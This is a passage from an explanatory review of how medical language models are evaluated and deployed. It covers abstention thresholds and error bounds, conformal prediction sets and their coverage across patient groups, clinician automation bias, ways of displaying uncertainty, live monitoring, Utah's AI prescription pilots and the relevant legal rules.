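| 20% | 9.8% | 35.4% | 44.8% | 54.3% |

Abstention helped Qwen a great deal in English but did little for Jais in Arabic, because Qwen's score ranked answers better (AUROC 0.73 versus 0.58). When a score barely separates right answers from wrong ones, no threshold will help much. The two collections differ in subject and level, so the table does not show that the Arabic language itself caused the higher error rates.

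### Adding a safety margin

Suppose a hospital tries a threshold on test cases and finds that 5% of the accepted answers are wrong. It can't promise 5% in future, because the test cases may have been lucky. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, add a margin for luck. For each candidate threshold, their method counts the accepted answers n and calculates an upper limit on the true error rate:

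upper limit = (wrong answers / n) + √[ln(1/γ) / (2n)]

Here γ is the chance that the upper limit is too low. The method then picks the threshold that accepts the most answers while keeping that limit within the target.

With 10 wrong answers out of 200 and γ at 5%, the simple formula gives an upper limit of 5% + 8.7% = 13.7%. An exact calculation from the binomial distribution gives a tighter limit of about 8.4%. Certifying an error rate of at most 5% takes at least 59 accepted answers with the exact calculation and 600 with the simple formula, even if none are wrong.

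Dong and Shinnou tested this on general-knowledge questions, with semantic entropy as the score. On TriviaQA, which requires written answers, Llama 3.1 8B got 11.5% wrong overall. With a 5% target and the exact limit, it answered 72% of the questions and got 4.2% of those wrong. Qwen2.5-3B got 16.3% wrong overall, and the method found an acceptable threshold for it in only 66 of 100 random splits of the data. In those splits, it answered about a quarter of the questions. For the older Vicuna-7B, the method found no acceptable threshold in 99 of 100 splits. A hospital can learn from such a failure that this model and score can't meet the target.

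The proof divides γ by the number of thresholds tested, because testing more thresholds makes it more likely that one will look acceptable by chance. The experiments omitted this correction on the grounds that the error rate changes almost steadily with the threshold. The measured error rates still averaged below the target in nearly every test.

### Giving the model an option to decline

A tester can let the model decline to answer instead of applying an external threshold. *Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, January 2026) tested this on about 1,000 questions from MedQA and 1,000 from AMBOSS, a commercial question bank. Each question had four versions: the original, one with an added option to abstain, one with the most important fact removed, and one with both changes. GPT-4.1 mini chose and removed the fact.

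These are the MedQA results for five of the models, without worked examples in the prompt:

| Model | Accuracy without the option | Accuracy with the option | Declined, full question | Declined, key fact missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 69% | 67% | 1% | 3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71% | 69% | 3% | 4% |
| MedGemma 4B | 53% | 50% | 1% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 61% | 55% | 13% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54% | 38% | 38% | 49% |

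Most models almost never declined to answer, even when the key fact was missing. Qwen2.5-7B declined often, but it also declined 38% of the complete questions, and its accuracy fell by 16 points. Removing the key fact raised its rate of declining by only 11 points, so whether it declined had little to do with whether the question was answerable.

A small check by human annotators supports this. They reviewed 49 questions with a fact removed and judged that a clinician would decline to answer or ask for more information on 38. The Qwen model declined to answer 5 of those 38, as well as 2 others it could have answered.

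The test may understate the models' ability to decline, because the prompt stated that one option was correct and instructed them to make their best effort to select it. Machcha and colleagues also found that step-by-step reasoning made little difference, but the prompt for this asked the models to output only the option, so they may not have reasoned at all. Worked examples, some with "abstain" as the right answer, helped a little. With four examples, Llama 3.1 8B declined 7% of the questions with a missing fact, up from 4%.

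The published tables list every abstention rate for the four GPT models as exactly zero, including on questions that had no option to abstain. These zeros look more like a default value than a measurement, so the results can't show whether GPT-4.1 or GPT-4o would decline to answer.

### Training a model to notice missing evidence

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis*, trained a model called ConfiDx to name a diagnosis, classify the evidence for it as sufficient or insufficient, and explain both answers. They built versions of it from four open models with 70 billion parameters each. The training notes came from MIMIC-IV, a database of records from a Boston hospital. The team checked each note against the official diagnostic criteria for the patient's disease, and masked part of the evidence in half the notes.

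In one case, the note suggested acute liver failure but did not meet one criterion for that diagnosis, the absence of earlier cirrhosis. ConfiDx gave that diagnosis but flagged it as uncertain. The original Llama model gave a wrong diagnosis.

The best of the four models recognised 5.7% of the incomplete notes before training and 65.8% afterwards. The published scores imply that about 77% of its warnings after training were right. On average, the four trained models recognised 47% of incomplete notes for six diseases that were not in the training data, and 50% of those from a second hospital, in Minnesota. But the second hospital's notes had the same kind of artificial gaps, so this result does not show how well ConfiDx recognises gaps in real notes. Only 21% to 25% of ConfiDx's explanations of why a case was uncertain were correct, even for diseases in the training data.

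Zhou and colleagues also compared ConfiDx with five larger models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, on 20 published case reports. The larger models correctly judged whether the evidence was sufficient in 45% to 65% of cases, although the prompt gave them the true diagnosis and its criteria. ConfiDx scored 80% to 90%. With only 20 cases, each one changes a score by five percentage points, and all five larger models are now old.

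The reader study used 200 notes about the six unfamiliar diseases. Clinicians made a diagnosis, ConfiDx received it and produced its own output, and the clinicians then gave a final answer. The main reported gains come from two experts, one from hepatology and one from an emergency department. With ConfiDx, they did 10.7% better at recognising uncertainty and 26.3% better at explaining it, but their diagnoses hardly improved. Some of the gain may come from taking a second look at each case, an effect the study did not test separately.

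ConfiDx's disagreements with the experts were a good warning of expert error, even though on its own it got fewer than 30% of diagnoses right for these diseases. The experts were wrong in 28 of the 42 cases where ConfiDx disagreed with them (67%), compared with 10 of the 158 where it agreed (6%). Rechecking only the disagreements would therefore have covered 28 of their 38 errors. Given its low accuracy on its own, ConfiDx must have relied heavily on the experts' answers when it agreed with them.

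### Offering a set of answers: split conformal prediction

A doctor facing an unclear case may prefer a short list to a refusal. Conformal prediction is a way to decide how long the list should be. The most common version, split conformal prediction, works like this:

1. **Collect calibration cases.** These are n cases with known diagnoses that played no part in training the model.
2. **Score each one.** The score is s = 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave to the right diagnosis. A high score means that the model did badly.
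3. **Find the cut-off.** Choose the acceptable miss rate α, sort the scores from smallest to largest, and take the one at position k:

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

The brackets mean rounding up. Call this score q.

4. **Build the set.** For a new patient, include every diagnosis for which 1 − p ≤ q.

Suppose a hospital has 19 calibration cases and wants the set to include the right diagnosis 90% of the time. Then k = 20 × 0.9 = 18. If the 18th smallest score is 0.85, the set includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.15. If a new patient's four possible diagnoses have probabilities of 0.55, 0.25, 0.14 and 0.06, the set contains the first two.

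This works because the new score is equally likely to land in any of the 20 positions in the sorted order, provided the new patient is the same kind of case as the other 19. The score therefore has an 18/20, or 90%, chance of landing in one of the first 18 positions, in which case the set contains the right diagnosis. This holds even if the model is inaccurate or its probabilities are poorly calibrated.

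The formal guarantee is

P(right diagnosis is in the set) ≥ 1 − α

if the calibration cases and the new patient are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change the probabilities. In practice, the patients, the style of the notes, the model and the prompt all have to stay the same.

The 90% is an average over possible new patients and possible draws of the calibration cases. It does not mean that this patient's set has a 90% chance of being right. With only 19 calibration cases, true coverage depends heavily on which cases are drawn, and about one hospital in 20 would have coverage below 77%. With 1,000 cases, about one in 20 would fall below 88%.

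The guarantee also counts all missed diagnoses equally, however dangerous they are. If the diagnosis with a probability of 0.14 is a torn aorta, the set leaves it out, although a doctor would want to see it. A hospital should have a separate rule for diagnoses that are too dangerous to omit.

### How useful the sets are

Mariya applied this method to Qwen and Jais with targets of 80%, 90% and 95%. Average coverage was within 0.6 percentage points of the target in all 24 settings, as the theory predicts. The sets themselves were often useless. At 90% coverage, after a standard recalibration of the probabilities, they looked like this:

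| | Average share of the options in the set | Sets with one option | Sets with every option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, English | 63% | 23% | 25% |
| Qwen, Arabic | 78% | 5% | 40% |
| Jais, English | 86% | 1% | 55% |
| Jais, Arabic | 89% | 0.2% | 67% |

Random selection would have to include 90% of the options to reach the same coverage, so Jais's Arabic sets carried almost no information.

Users would probably trust single-answer sets the most, but these were right less than 90% of the time (87% for Qwen in English and 78% in Arabic). Sets that contain every option always include the correct answer, which raises the average. Without them, Qwen's coverage was about 87% in English and 84% in Arabic. Coverage also varied by subject, reaching only 81% for English microbiology questions and 78% for Arabic surgery questions, though both figures come from small samples.

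Set size can also mislead because adding an answer option can by itself enlarge a set. Machcha and colleagues used set size as their measure of uncertainty and found that sets grew much more when they added the option to abstain than when they removed a key fact. They take this as a sign that the option makes models more aware of their uncertainty. But when GPT-4o mini got the step-by-step prompt on MedQA, adding the option raised the average set size from 5.00 to 6.00. The set contained every available option both times, so the growth doesn't measure the model's uncertainty.

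### When new patients differ

In the hospital example, coverage is the share of patients for whom the model gives the right diagnosis a probability of at least 0.15, which the hospital measured on its own patients. If another hospital uses the same cut-off, but its doctors write in abbreviations the model handles badly, that share might be 75%. The output would not reveal this. If the model gives high probabilities to wrong diagnoses, its sets might even be shorter than at the first hospital.

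A change in the mix of diseases can have the same effect. Suppose the sets contain the right diagnosis for 94% of patients with common conditions and 54% of those with rare ones. If one patient in ten has a rare condition, coverage is 90%. At a referral centre where four in ten have one, coverage is 0.6 × 94% + 0.4 × 54% = 78%, although the model and the cut-off are the same.

Mariya calibrated each language separately, which is why coverage held in both. The study did not test the English cut-off on Arabic questions, but it would probably have fallen short of 90% coverage, because Qwen's answer sets had to be larger in Arabic to reach that level.

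Shrestha and Kim (2026) present evidence in *Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains* that a cut-off may not carry over from one kind of document to another. They had models pick out medical terms, such as drugs, symptoms and findings, from 1,000 US drug labels and 100 chest X-ray reports. On the labels, GPT-4.1 was right 97.7% of the time and mostly underconfident. On the X-ray reports, about 80% of the terms it extracted were right, and it was overconfident.

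Part of this reversal may come from how the terms were scored. GPT-5 mini graded the terms from drug labels, while terms from X-ray reports had to match a physician's annotation exactly, so a correct finding with one extra word would count as a confident error. Still, a hospital would be unwise to set a confidence cut-off using one kind of document and apply it to the other.

Shrestha and Kim used a method related to conformal prediction that limits the share of errors among accepted terms. With a 5% limit, a single cut-off for all the drug labels accepted every term, because only 2.3% were wrong overall. The much larger and more accurate section on side effects dominated this average. When each section had its own cut-off, the method rejected 42% of the terms about contraindications, 60% of those about drug interactions and all of those about use in children, about a quarter of which were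 wrong.

On the X-ray reports, no cut-off met a 5% limit. With a 10% limit, GPT-4.1 lost 59% of its terms and Llama 4 Maverick lost 20%. Llama's confidence scores were better at separating right terms from wrong ones. Both models lost every finding that the radiologist had described as uncertain, with phrases such as "cannot exclude".

Errors exceeded the 10% limit on the test data, where 12.4% of GPT-4.1's accepted terms and 13.0% of Llama's were wrong. The paper describes the limit as guaranteed, but the method picks a cut-off at which the error rate on the calibration data just meets the limit, leaving no margin for chance variation. The upper limit that Dong and Shinnou calculate would help with this. The test was also easier than real use, because the team split the data by term, so terms from the same report could appear in both halves.

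### Written answers

Conformal prediction needs a list of candidates, and a free-text answer doesn't come with one. Karimi, Meyappan and Samavi (2026), in *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy*, get round this by calculating a form of semantic entropy from ten answers, scaled to between 0 and 1, and raising it when the largest group of answers looks fragile, for example because its answers are few or only loosely similar. If u is the original uncertainty and λ a factor between 1 and 2 that grows with fragility, the new score is

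û = λu / [1 + (λ − 1)u]

In their example, the system is asked for the capital of Australia. Nine of the ten answers are Sydney and one is Canberra, which gives an uncertainty of 0.55. This is below the cut-off of 0.58, so without the adjustment the system would answer "Sydney". The adjustment raises the uncertainty to 0.62, so the system abstains.

The adjustment can't catch an error that the model repeats in all ten answers, because u is then 0, and so is û.

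The method also guarantees less than the paper's abstract suggests, which is a limit on the error rate among accepted answers. The theorem guarantees only that the system will accept at least a chosen share of the *correct* answers, such as 90%. Suppose a model gets 500 of 1,000 questions right, and the system accepts 450 of the right answers and 300 of the wrong ones. The theorem holds, but 40% of the accepted answers are wrong. In the team's own tests, on general rather than medical questions, the system accepted 76% of the answers at a 10% target, and 8.8% of those were wrong. That good result depended on how well the score ranked the answers, not on the theorem. For written medical advice, the method of Dong and Shinnou is the better starting point because it limits the error rate that a hospital cares about.

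### How an average hides a group

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, of whom 900 belong to group A and 100 to group B. The sets contain the right diagnosis for 92% of group A and 72% of group B. Overall coverage is

(900 × 0.92 + 100 × 0.72) / 1,000 = (828 + 72) / 1,000 = 90%

The hospital has met its target, yet patients in group B are 3.5 times as likely to have their diagnosis left out (28% against 8%). Overall calibration can hide a similar gap. If the model states 80% confidence for everyone and is right for 82% of group A and 62% of group B, it is perfectly calibrated overall.

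The obvious remedy is to calibrate within each group. The hospital sorts the calibration scores of group g separately and takes the one at position

k = ⌈(n_g + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where n_g is the number of calibration cases from that group. Each group then gets its own cut-off and its own 90% guarantee.

This takes a lot of data. With fewer than nine cases from a group, k is larger than the number of scores, and the only way to guarantee 90% coverage is to include every diagnosis. Small groups also get unreliable cut-offs. Five racial groups, two sexes and four age bands make 40 combinations, so 1,000 calibration cases leave an average of 25 for each. With 25 cases, true coverage would fall below about 82% one time in 20.

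Equal coverage can also leave care unequal. If the model is worse at diagnosing group B, that group's sets have to be longer to reach 90% coverage, and a doctor learns less from a list of five diagnoses than from a list of two. Separate cut-offs also conflict with the standard that matched patients should get the same answer, because two patients with identical symptoms and probabilities could get different lists if one group's cut-off is 0.15 and the other's is 0.10. Some hospitals may decide this is justified, since a common cut-off would leave out the right diagnosis more often for one group. They should make that choice openly, as the dispute over the kidney equation shows.

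### Doing without group labels

A 90% guarantee for every individual patient would be better still, but no method can provide one with useful sets and without assumptions about the data. A hospital may have only one patient with a particular combination of characteristics, and one case is not enough to estimate a rate.

In October 2026, Zhong, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability*, proposed a compromise that doesn't need to know anyone's group. It learns a few typical patterns of error from the data, and treats each patient as a mixture of them:

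F(s | x) = Σ wₖ(x) · Fₖ(s)

Fₖ(s) is the share of cases following pattern k that have a score of s or less, and wₖ(x) is how closely patient x follows that pattern. F therefore turns a raw score into a percentile among similar patients. The usual cut-off rule then applies to the percentiles.

Suppose there are two patterns, one for easy cases and one for hard ones. A score of 0.85 is at the 98th percentile for easy cases but only the 80th for hard ones. For a patient who is 25% easy and 75% hard, the percentile is 0.25 × 98 + 0.75 × 80 = 84.5. If the cut-off is 90, a diagnosis with this score is included in that patient's set but excluded for a purely easy patient, for whom the percentile is 98. Patients whose cases are hard for the model therefore get larger sets of diagnoses, whatever their race or sex.

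Zhong and colleagues report that this narrowed the gaps in coverage between groups, with sets about the same size as those of other methods or smaller. Their proof guarantees coverage only on average over all patients. The gaps shrink only as far as the learned patterns match the real ones. If the model's mistakes in group B look no different from its mistakes elsewhere, the method will not find them. It also uses the internal values of a classifier with a fixed list of labels, so a hospital could not apply it to a hosted chatbot without modification.

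### How abstention can widen a gap

Abstention reduces errors most in the groups where the confidence score works best. Qwen's results in English and Arabic illustrate this, although they compare two sets of questions rather than two groups of patients. The gap in error rates grew from 13 percentage points when Qwen answered every question to 26 points when it answered only the fifth of each set with the highest confidence scores. Both error rates fell, but the English one fell much further.

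A biased answer can also look certain. In Wong's headache test, Gemini recommended the emergency room to a third of 38-year-old men and to no women of that age. Suppose a clinic had used agreement between repeated answers as its confidence score, with a threshold of 80%. The answers about the emergency room agreed only 67% of the time for men, so the system would have abstained and referred their cases to a person. The answers for women agreed every time, so the system would have told them to make an appointment. If Wong is right that these symptoms always need urgent assessment, the safety measure would have protected only the men.

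The opposite can happen too. If a model is less confident about messages in imperfect English, it will abstain more often for people who write that way. They avoid some wrong answers but also get less help, and "please see a doctor" is of little use to someone who can't get an appointment.

An auditor should report, for each patient group, the share of cases the system answered, the error rate among those answers, and what happened to the patients whose cases it declined, because a single error rate across all answered cases does not show any of these.

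### The missing labels

Very little of this evidence covers both patient groups and medical language models. Machcha and colleagues tested language models on exam questions, as did Mariya, but neither study compared patient groups. Zhou and colleagues used real notes but reported results by disease and hospital. Shrestha and Kim compared sections of documents. Zhong and colleagues did study patient groups, but with classifiers. The two methods for written answers were tested on general questions.

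The main obstacle is the data. Measuring coverage by group requires cases with reliable records of both the diagnosis and the patient's group. Exam questions and hospital records often lack reliable group information, and a chatbot usually has only the information the user chooses to mention. Zhong and colleagues build the sets without group labels, but checking that group B is covered still requires knowing which patients belong to it.

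The check also needs a fair number of patients. If the sets contain the right diagnosis for 90 of 100 patients in a group, the 95% confidence interval for true coverage is roughly 83% to 95%.

Identity swaps partly avoid the problem, because the tester writes the group label into the case. A hospital could run its abstention rule or its conformal sets on matched versions of the same vignettes, and compare how often each version gets an answer and how often the set contains the right one. This would catch a system that abstains more often when the patient is Black. Like any identity swap, it would miss failures that come from real differences in patients' illnesses or notes, and the hospital would have to collect patients' group labels to find those.

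## Using the measurements in patient care

Patient care depends on how people use a model, as well as on whether its answers are fair and its confidence scores accurate. People leave out symptoms, ignore good advice and follow bad advice. Testers can't observe this behavior when they give the model a prewritten vignette.

### A model alone and a model in use

The clearest evidence comes from *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised study that Bean, Payne and colleagues published in 2026. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema, and agreed on the right course of action for each, from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The team asked 1,298 UK adults to play the patient, decide what to do and name the conditions they had considered.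 Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

The team also gave each scenario directly to the models:

| Model | Named a relevant condition, alone | Named one in conversation with a participant | Chose the right action, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
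| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Participants who used the models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often but had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13).

Information got lost in both directions between participants and the models. In 16 of the 30 conversations the team read, the participant's first message gave only part of the relevant information, and in 7 of those 16 the participant added more symptoms later. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only 34% were right. Of the conditions in participants' final lists, 39% were right, so participants couldn't reliably tell the good suggestions from the bad ones. A reliable confidence score for each suggestion might have helped, but the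 study didn't test one.

Small differences in wording also affected the model's advice. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain bleed in very similar messages. One received advice to lie down in a dark room, and the other received advice to seek emergency care.

Tests without human participants did not predict these failures. The models' scores on exam questions about the same topics were largely uncorrelated with their results with participants. When language models played the patients, the results were better than with real people and did not reproduce the variation among real people.

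All three models are now old, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing symptoms. The participants were also not ill, so they may have put less effort into the conversation than a worried patient would. The commentary *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* concludes that patients should not use public chatbots for diagnosis or triage. The study does show that these three models didn't help, but most people in the control group also chose the wrong action, so searching the internet is not a safe alternative.

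### What wrong advice does to doctors

Doctors know which facts matter, but they also gain less from a good model than one might expect. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians up to six cases each. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that physicians with access to a language model had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those using conventional resources, and that the difference was not significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians using conventional resources.

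*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two later trials with better results. In one, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks but took longer. In the other, AI advice improved diagnosis whether doctors got it as a first or a second opinion. Doctors working with the model did not clearly beat the model alone in either trial. One reason, according to the NOHARM researchers, is that doctors often left out the model's good suggestions.

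Doctors can also follow bad suggestions, a tendency called automation bias. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. This table shows how often the radiologists rated a mammogram correctly:

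| Experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced readers got more than half of these cases wrong. The suggestions were invented for the experiment and did not come from a language model, so the effect may be larger or smaller with written advice.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* is a randomised trial of written AI advice, run in Pakistan in 2025. All the doctors had training in AI and could ignore the model. Half got ChatGPT suggestions without errors, and the other half got suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The newsletter AI-Rx reports average scores of 84.9% for the first group and 73.3% for the second. If the errors affected only the three cases that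 contained them, accuracy in those cases fell by about 23 percentage points. Both groups had AI advice, so the trial measures the effect of wrong advice and not the effect of using AI, although the newsletter attributes the lower score to "AI exposure".

*AI Consilium* describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not prevent this. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's list of possible diagnoses helped less experienced physicians but not specialists, and biased responses removed much of the benefit. To find out whether a model's bias against women affects their care, researchers would need to give doctors matched male and female cases with the model's advice and compare the doctors' decisions.

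In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), which tested an image model, pathologists were shown a wrong prediction in 120 of 5,264 readings. In 12 of these, the pathologist adopted the prediction and made an error as a result. That is 0.2% of all readings but 10% of those with a wrong prediction. Such errors were rare mostly because the model was accurate, and partly because the pathologists were sceptical of its predictions.

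### Ways to show uncertainty

A good display of uncertainty should lead people to accept right answers and question wrong ones. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) compared several displays in a study of 272 US adults recruited online, who were not clinicians and had an average age of 37. Participants looked at facts about 40 people and guessed whether each earned more than $80,000 a year. Most participants also saw suggestions from a small prediction program that was right 80% of the time. Half of its wrong suggestions came with misleadingly high confidence.

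The last two columns give the odds of following a wrong suggestion, compared with people who saw the suggestion and nothing else:

| What participants saw | Right answers | Odds of following it, misleadingly high confidence | Odds of following it, suitably low confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suggestion | 78.0% | – | – |
| Suggestion only | 79.0% | 1 | 1 |
| Suggestion and overall accuracy (80%) | 79.6% | 1.31 | 1.38 |
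| Suggestion and its confidence score | 82.5% | 2.79 | 0.61 |
| Suggestion and accuracy on similar people | 81.5% | 1.88 | 0.55 |

Stating the overall accuracy did not significantly improve results over working alone, probably because a figure like "80%" does not show which suggestions are wrong. Confidence scores and accuracy on similar people both significantly improved results. But they also made people more likely to follow a wrong suggestion that came with high confidence, so an overconfident score can be worse than none.

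In September 2026, members of the same team retold these results for doctors in *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026). Its abstract states that accuracy on similar cases was "especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident". The original results do not support this. In those cases, showing this accuracy nearly doubled the odds of following the wrong suggestion. It was less harmful than the plain confidence score, but the difference was not significant. The plain score also led to slightly more right answers.

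Its advantage over the suggestion alone was 2.5 percentage points, with a standard error of about 1.7, so chance could explain it. Participants also learned whether they were right after every guess, and doctors rarely get that feedback. The study gives good reason to stop relying on overall accuracy figures, but it is weak evidence that a record of similar cases is the best replacement.

Showing doctors how often a model was right in similar past cases is worth testing in hospitals, because a doctor can easily understand "right in 41 of the last 50 cases like this one". This requires a log of checked answers and a sensible rule for which cases count as similar. The log could also show whether the model is less accurate for one group of patients.

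*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) tested ways of displaying a model's uncertainty to 192 people answering medical questions. Marking single words as uncertain made people agree with the model more. Showing uncertainty for the whole answer or for each reasoning step did not, but it lowered people's confidence in their own answers. People who saw it for each step also did fewer internet searches and checked fewer links, so more detail may lead people to rely on the display instead of checking the facts.

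*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial with 72 physicians trained in AI, comes closer to clinical use. According to the trial's entry on Syfrah, half of the model's recommendations contain deliberate errors. The treatment group first sees ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical questions, then a colour-coded confidence signal for each recommendation. Because the same group sees both displays, the trial cannot show which of them caused any benefit.

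Hedging words such as "possibly" are easy to read but vague. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites research showing that models hedge too little and choose their hedging words inconsistently. A service that uses them should tie them to measured results. For example, the software could write "likely" only when answers with similar scores have been right 70% to 90% of the time, and print the number beside it.

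The experiments described here did not test answer sets or follow-up questions, but both have clear uses. An answer set, such as a short list of diagnoses, suits a doctor who can order a test to choose between them, but is of little use to a patient at home. A follow-up question is better when a fact is missing, as in half of the first messages that Bean and colleagues read. But if the message already describes an emergency, the system should tell the patient to go to hospital before it asks anything else.

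On this evidence, it is reasonable to start by showing doctors a recalibrated number and giving patients a clear instruction with follow-up questions. Whoever runs the service should then test the display with real users, including on cases where the model gives a wrong answer with high confidence.

### Monitoring a live service

Models, prompts and patients all change, so a hospital needs several checks while the service is running.

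**Sampled human review.** Clinicians regularly check a random sample of answers, because complaints and obvious failures reveal little about errors that nobody noticed. Automation bias may lead reviewers to agree with the model's answer if they see it first, so for part of the sample they should decide on their own before seeing it. The hospital can also insert a few answers it knows are wrong and count how many the reviewers catch.

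To test for bias, the hospital should keep a private set of matched vignettes with paraphrases and run it after every change to the model or prompt, applying the same limits it uses when re-testing after a correction. It should also run the set on a fixed schedule, because the company behind a hosted model may change it without notice.

**Calibration against confirmed outcomes.** If the model's confidence scores are p, it should get about Σp answers right. The hospital compares this with the number that later turn out to be right:

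z = (number right − Σp) / √[Σ p(1 − p)]

Suppose the model gives 400 answers in a month, all with 90% confidence. If its confidence scores are still calibrated, it should get about 360 right, with a standard deviation of 6. Getting only 340 right would be 3.3 standard deviations below that, which is very unlikely.

Confirming the outcomes is the difficult part. Patients who go to hospital get tests, but those who follow advice to stay at home may never get a diagnosis. If the hospital counts only confirmed diagnoses, it will miss many of the most dangerous errors. It should follow up a random sample of patients, including those who received high-confidence advice to stay at home.

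Staff can easily explain away a bad month if nobody has set an alarm limit beforehand. But a limit that is too strict causes false alarms. A hospital that tracks 20 measures every month makes 240 checks a year. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the hospital will get about 12 a year, and staff will learn to ignore them. With the limit at z = −3, it would get only about one false alarm every three years across all 20 measures.

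That limit is slow to detect problems in small groups. If 40 of the 400 answers concern one group of patients, a model with 90% accuracy should get 36 of them right. The alarm would go off only if it got 30 or fewer right, an accuracy of 75% or less. Combining several months of answers makes the test more sensitive but delays the warning. Each alarm needs a planned response, such as going back to full human review.

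### Utah's staged review

Utah provides a real example of human checks that loosen with experience. A state office can temporarily waive certain state rules so that companies can test AI under supervision. Three of its pilots let AI systems handle prescriptions, under the stages set out in Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic Final Agreement* (2026), Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Utah's First-in-the-Nation Regulatory Innovation* and ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026):

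| Pilot | Physician checks before issue | Physician checks after issue | Later checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic: renewals of common drugs | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |
| Legion: renewals of psychiatric drugs | First 250 requests; over 98% agreement needed | Next 1,000 requests; over 99% agreement needed | Random sample each month |
| Nolla: new acne prescriptions | First 100 patients | 500 patients | Weekly sample |

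The state later tightened the Doctronic rule, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Each group of drugs now needs its own 250 prescriptions before it can move to the second stage. In pilots that start new treatments, such as Nolla's, the company must also report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, which pauses the system's independent decisions and brings back full physician review.

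The pilots also limit what the AI can do. None of them covers controlled substances, and Nolla's system can choose only from approved treatments applied to the skin. These limits probably protect patients more than any confidence score could.

Agreement rates from so few decisions are imprecise and can miss rare errors. If physicians disagree with 4 of Legion's first 250 decisions, the pilot passes with 98.4% agreement, but the 95% confidence interval for the true rate of disagreement runs from about 0.4% to 4%. If one decision in 1,000 is dangerous, there is a 78% chance that the first 250 contain none, and a 29% chance that the first 1,250 contain none. Agreement is also weaker evidence when the physician has already seen the AI's decision.

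In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board called for the immediate suspension of the Doctronic pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), saying that a physician still reviewed every renewal. That answered the immediate concern but not the one about later stages. The campaign group Public Citizen objects in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that human review becomes occasional instead of continuous. The objection is fair, because a 10% sample can measure an error rate but leaves nine out of ten patients without a second check. The case for loosening review therefore depends on the error rate being very low by then.

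About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents and no disagreements rated above "minor-to-moderate risk". There was no robust evidence of benefit, and data on specific patient populations were planned for later. The best time to compare groups for bias is earlier, in the first stage, when a physician reviews every decision. Otherwise a pilot could reach the required overall agreement while doing badly for a small group.

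### Legal duties

Utah can waive only its own rules. Law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that the Nolla pilot raises the question of whether the system is a medical device that needs approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

Four sets of rules matter most for the tests described here:

- **Section 1557 of the US Affordable Care Act** bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. Under the 2024 rule, providers must make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use traits such as race, sex or age, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them.
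- **US health-software transparency rules**, also from 2024, require makers of certified record systems to give users information about the predictive tools they supply, including how the developer tested them for validity and fairness. In late 2025 the government proposed removing this requirement.
- **FDA guidance**, revised in January 2026, explains which decision software counts as a medical device. To stay outside device regulation, software generally has to be for health professionals and let them review the basis for its recommendations. A tool that advises patients directly does not qualify for this exemption.
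- **The EU AI Act** classes many medical AI systems as high-risk. Their makers have to check their data for bias, state the system's accuracy, and design it so that the people overseeing it can guard against automation bias. These duties were due to start in August 2026 or August 2027, depending on the system, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them.

Regulators have been revising these rules, so a hospital should check which versions are in force. As adopted, none of them specifies a bias test or sets a maximum flip rate or calibration error. A hospital that wants a limit on missed emergencies in each patient group has to choose one itself and write it into its contract with the supplier.
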